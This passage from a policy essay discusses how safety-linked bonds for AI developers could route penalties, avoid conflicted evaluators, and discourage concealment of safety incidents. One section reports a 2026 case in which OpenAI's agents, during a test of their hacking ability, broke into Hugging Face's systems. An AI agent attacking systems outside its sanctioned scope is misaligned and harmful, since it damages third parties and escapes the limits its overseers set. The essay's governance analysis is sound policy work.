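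A regulator would have the legal power to collect the penalty, but it might also be able to cause a miss by making the developer change its policy. A national treasury with no role in AI safety would be a safer recipient. But it would have little reason to pursue $25 million, so the bondholders' trustee would need a duty to collect the money and pass it on.

An escrow account for remedial work would mostly pay for safety work the developer should have done anyway. It could help after a specific failure, for example by paying to rebuild a faulty monitoring system. If a developer drops a pledge to pause, there is no comparable repair to fund, because restoring the pledge costs nothing until the developer has to pause.

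Rival developers might be good at spotting a missed target, but they would be poor recipients of the penalty. If a developer would drop its pledge in response to a rival's progress, the rival could earn the penalty by speeding up. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes an alternative in which rivals pay. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other leading developers would pay the rest in proportion to their own riskiness. This would give each developer a reason to monitor the others and prevent a disaster.

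### Why the judge should not profit from a miss

An evaluator that receives the penalty would be deciding whether it is owed $25 million a year. Safety commitments leave room for judgment, so it could lean towards finding a miss without falsifying anything. For example, it might have to decide whether a promise to pause "where appropriate" is weaker than an unqualified promise to pause. Even if it decided fairly, the developer could cite the payment to dispute the result.

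An evaluator hired by the developer has the opposite problem, because reporting a miss could lose it future work. If its contract is worth $2 million a year and it expects to lose five years of work by reporting a miss, doing so would cost it $10 million. Paying it $25 million for a miss would leave it $15 million better off if it reported one. A payment of $10 million would exactly offset the loss, but only if the bond's drafters had correctly guessed the value of the future contracts.

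It would be better to remove both incentives. The developer could pay a fixed fee in advance, and a neutral body could choose the evaluator. Papyshev and colleagues suggest assigning auditors in rotation from an approved pool, barring them from selling advice to the same developer, and never tying their pay to the result. They also suggest random reviews of the auditors' reports. These rules would also suit a safety-linked bond.

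The rules should cover the research fund's grants too. AI Frontiers names METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute as groups whose work could contribute to a safety index. Groups like these would be obvious candidates for research grants. If METR found that a developer had missed its target and the fund then gave METR $5 million of the penalty, METR would have profited from its own decision. The fund should therefore not give the evaluator grants when it makes its decision or for several years afterwards.

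### Penalties for reported incidents

A bond could set a target for safety incidents, such as no serious security breach in a year, instead of testing whether the developer kept a published commitment. This target would be closer to the harm that people want to prevent, but the developer often knows about an incident before anyone else. If reporting an incident triggers the penalty, the developer has a reason not to report it.

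Suppose each reported incident costs the developer P, and outsiders would discover a concealed incident with probability q. If they did, the developer would owe P plus an extra penalty K for concealing it. Looking only at these payments, the developer would report when:

P < q × (P + K)

If the penalty for an incident (P) is $25 million and a concealed incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, the extra penalty for concealment (K) must be more than $100 million to make disclosure cheaper on average. If the chance is only 5%, K must be more than $475 million. Without an extra penalty, concealment would be cheaper on average unless discovery was certain.

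The developer could also avoid looking for problems, and the bond could reward it for knowing less about its own systems. A company that runs fewer tests finds fewer failures, and a narrow definition of "serious" leaves fewer to report.

American aviation regulators face a similar problem, and they often waive penalties for pilots who report unintentional violations within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. A bond could likewise waive the penalty for incidents the developer reported promptly, and penalize only those it concealed or failed to fix. Investors would then learn more about the developer's safety. The bond would do less to discourage the incidents themselves, although the developer would still face lawsuits and regulators.

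Penalties for weakening published commitments could similarly lead developers to publish fewer or vaguer ones, because a developer cannot be penalized for weakening a pledge it never made, and a vague pledge is harder to weaken. Lenders could respond by offering lower interest rates for stronger pledges, but the mixed evidence on sustainability-linked bonds gives little assurance that they would.

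### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the attack and the company's response.

A bond that tested only a published pledge to pause would not have counted the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents as a miss. If the bond had covered serious incidents and paid its holders, the penalty would have gone to OpenAI's lenders and none of it to Hugging Face. For example, a 25-basis-point penalty on Bank of America's $520 million credit line would have paid the bank up to $1.3 million a year. The attack might have increased the bank's risk as a lender, but Hugging Face was the company attacked. It could have claimed damages in court with or without the bond.

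Paying the penalty to a research fund would have avoided rewarding the lenders, but it still would not have compensated Hugging Face. A clause that paid injured parties could have done so. Injured parties may also be the first to notice an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, so OpenAI could not have concealed the breach by saying nothing.

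An injured company should not receive more than it lost. A company that lost $5 million and received $25 million would profit from the attack and might have less reason to protect itself against the next one. It might also agree to drop its claim in return for a commercial deal with the developer. The bond could limit what the company receives to proven losses that nobody else has covered, and send the rest of the penalty to a recipient that the company and the developer could not change by agreement.

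### Splitting the penalty

A bond could give a small share of the penalty to whoever proves that the borrower missed its target, since outsiders may need to spend time and money to prove it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can similarly pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where it imposes more than $1 million in penalties.

In the $10 billion example, a reward of 5% of the penalty would be $1.25 million a year, or $5 million over four years. Someone with a 10% chance of proving a hidden miss could justify spending up to $500,000 on the investigation. Under an ordinary step-up shared among a hundred holders with $100 million of the bond each, a holder would gain only $1 million over four years, and with the same chance of success could justify spending up to $100,000.

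The table shows how the first year's $25 million might be divided. In the second case, the developer conceals an incident that causes another company $8 million of uncompensated damage.

| Recipient | Published pledge weakened | Incident concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Person who proves the miss | $0 | $1.25 million |
| Injured company | $0 | $8 million |
| Safety research fund | $25 million | $15.75 million |
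| Bondholders | $0 | $0 |

In the first case, where a developer changes a public document, the whole penalty would go to the fund because nobody needs a reward to notice the change. In the second, anyone outside the evaluator could claim the reward, including a bondholder or an employee who took no part in the incident. The evaluator would still decide the claim for a fixed fee. People who brought claims without a reasonable basis could have to pay for the review, which would discourage speculative accusations.

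The reward should be small because the developer might arrange for a friendly claimant to prove the miss and return the money. On a $100 million penalty, the developer could recover at most $5 million if the reward were 5%, compared with $50 million if it were 50%.
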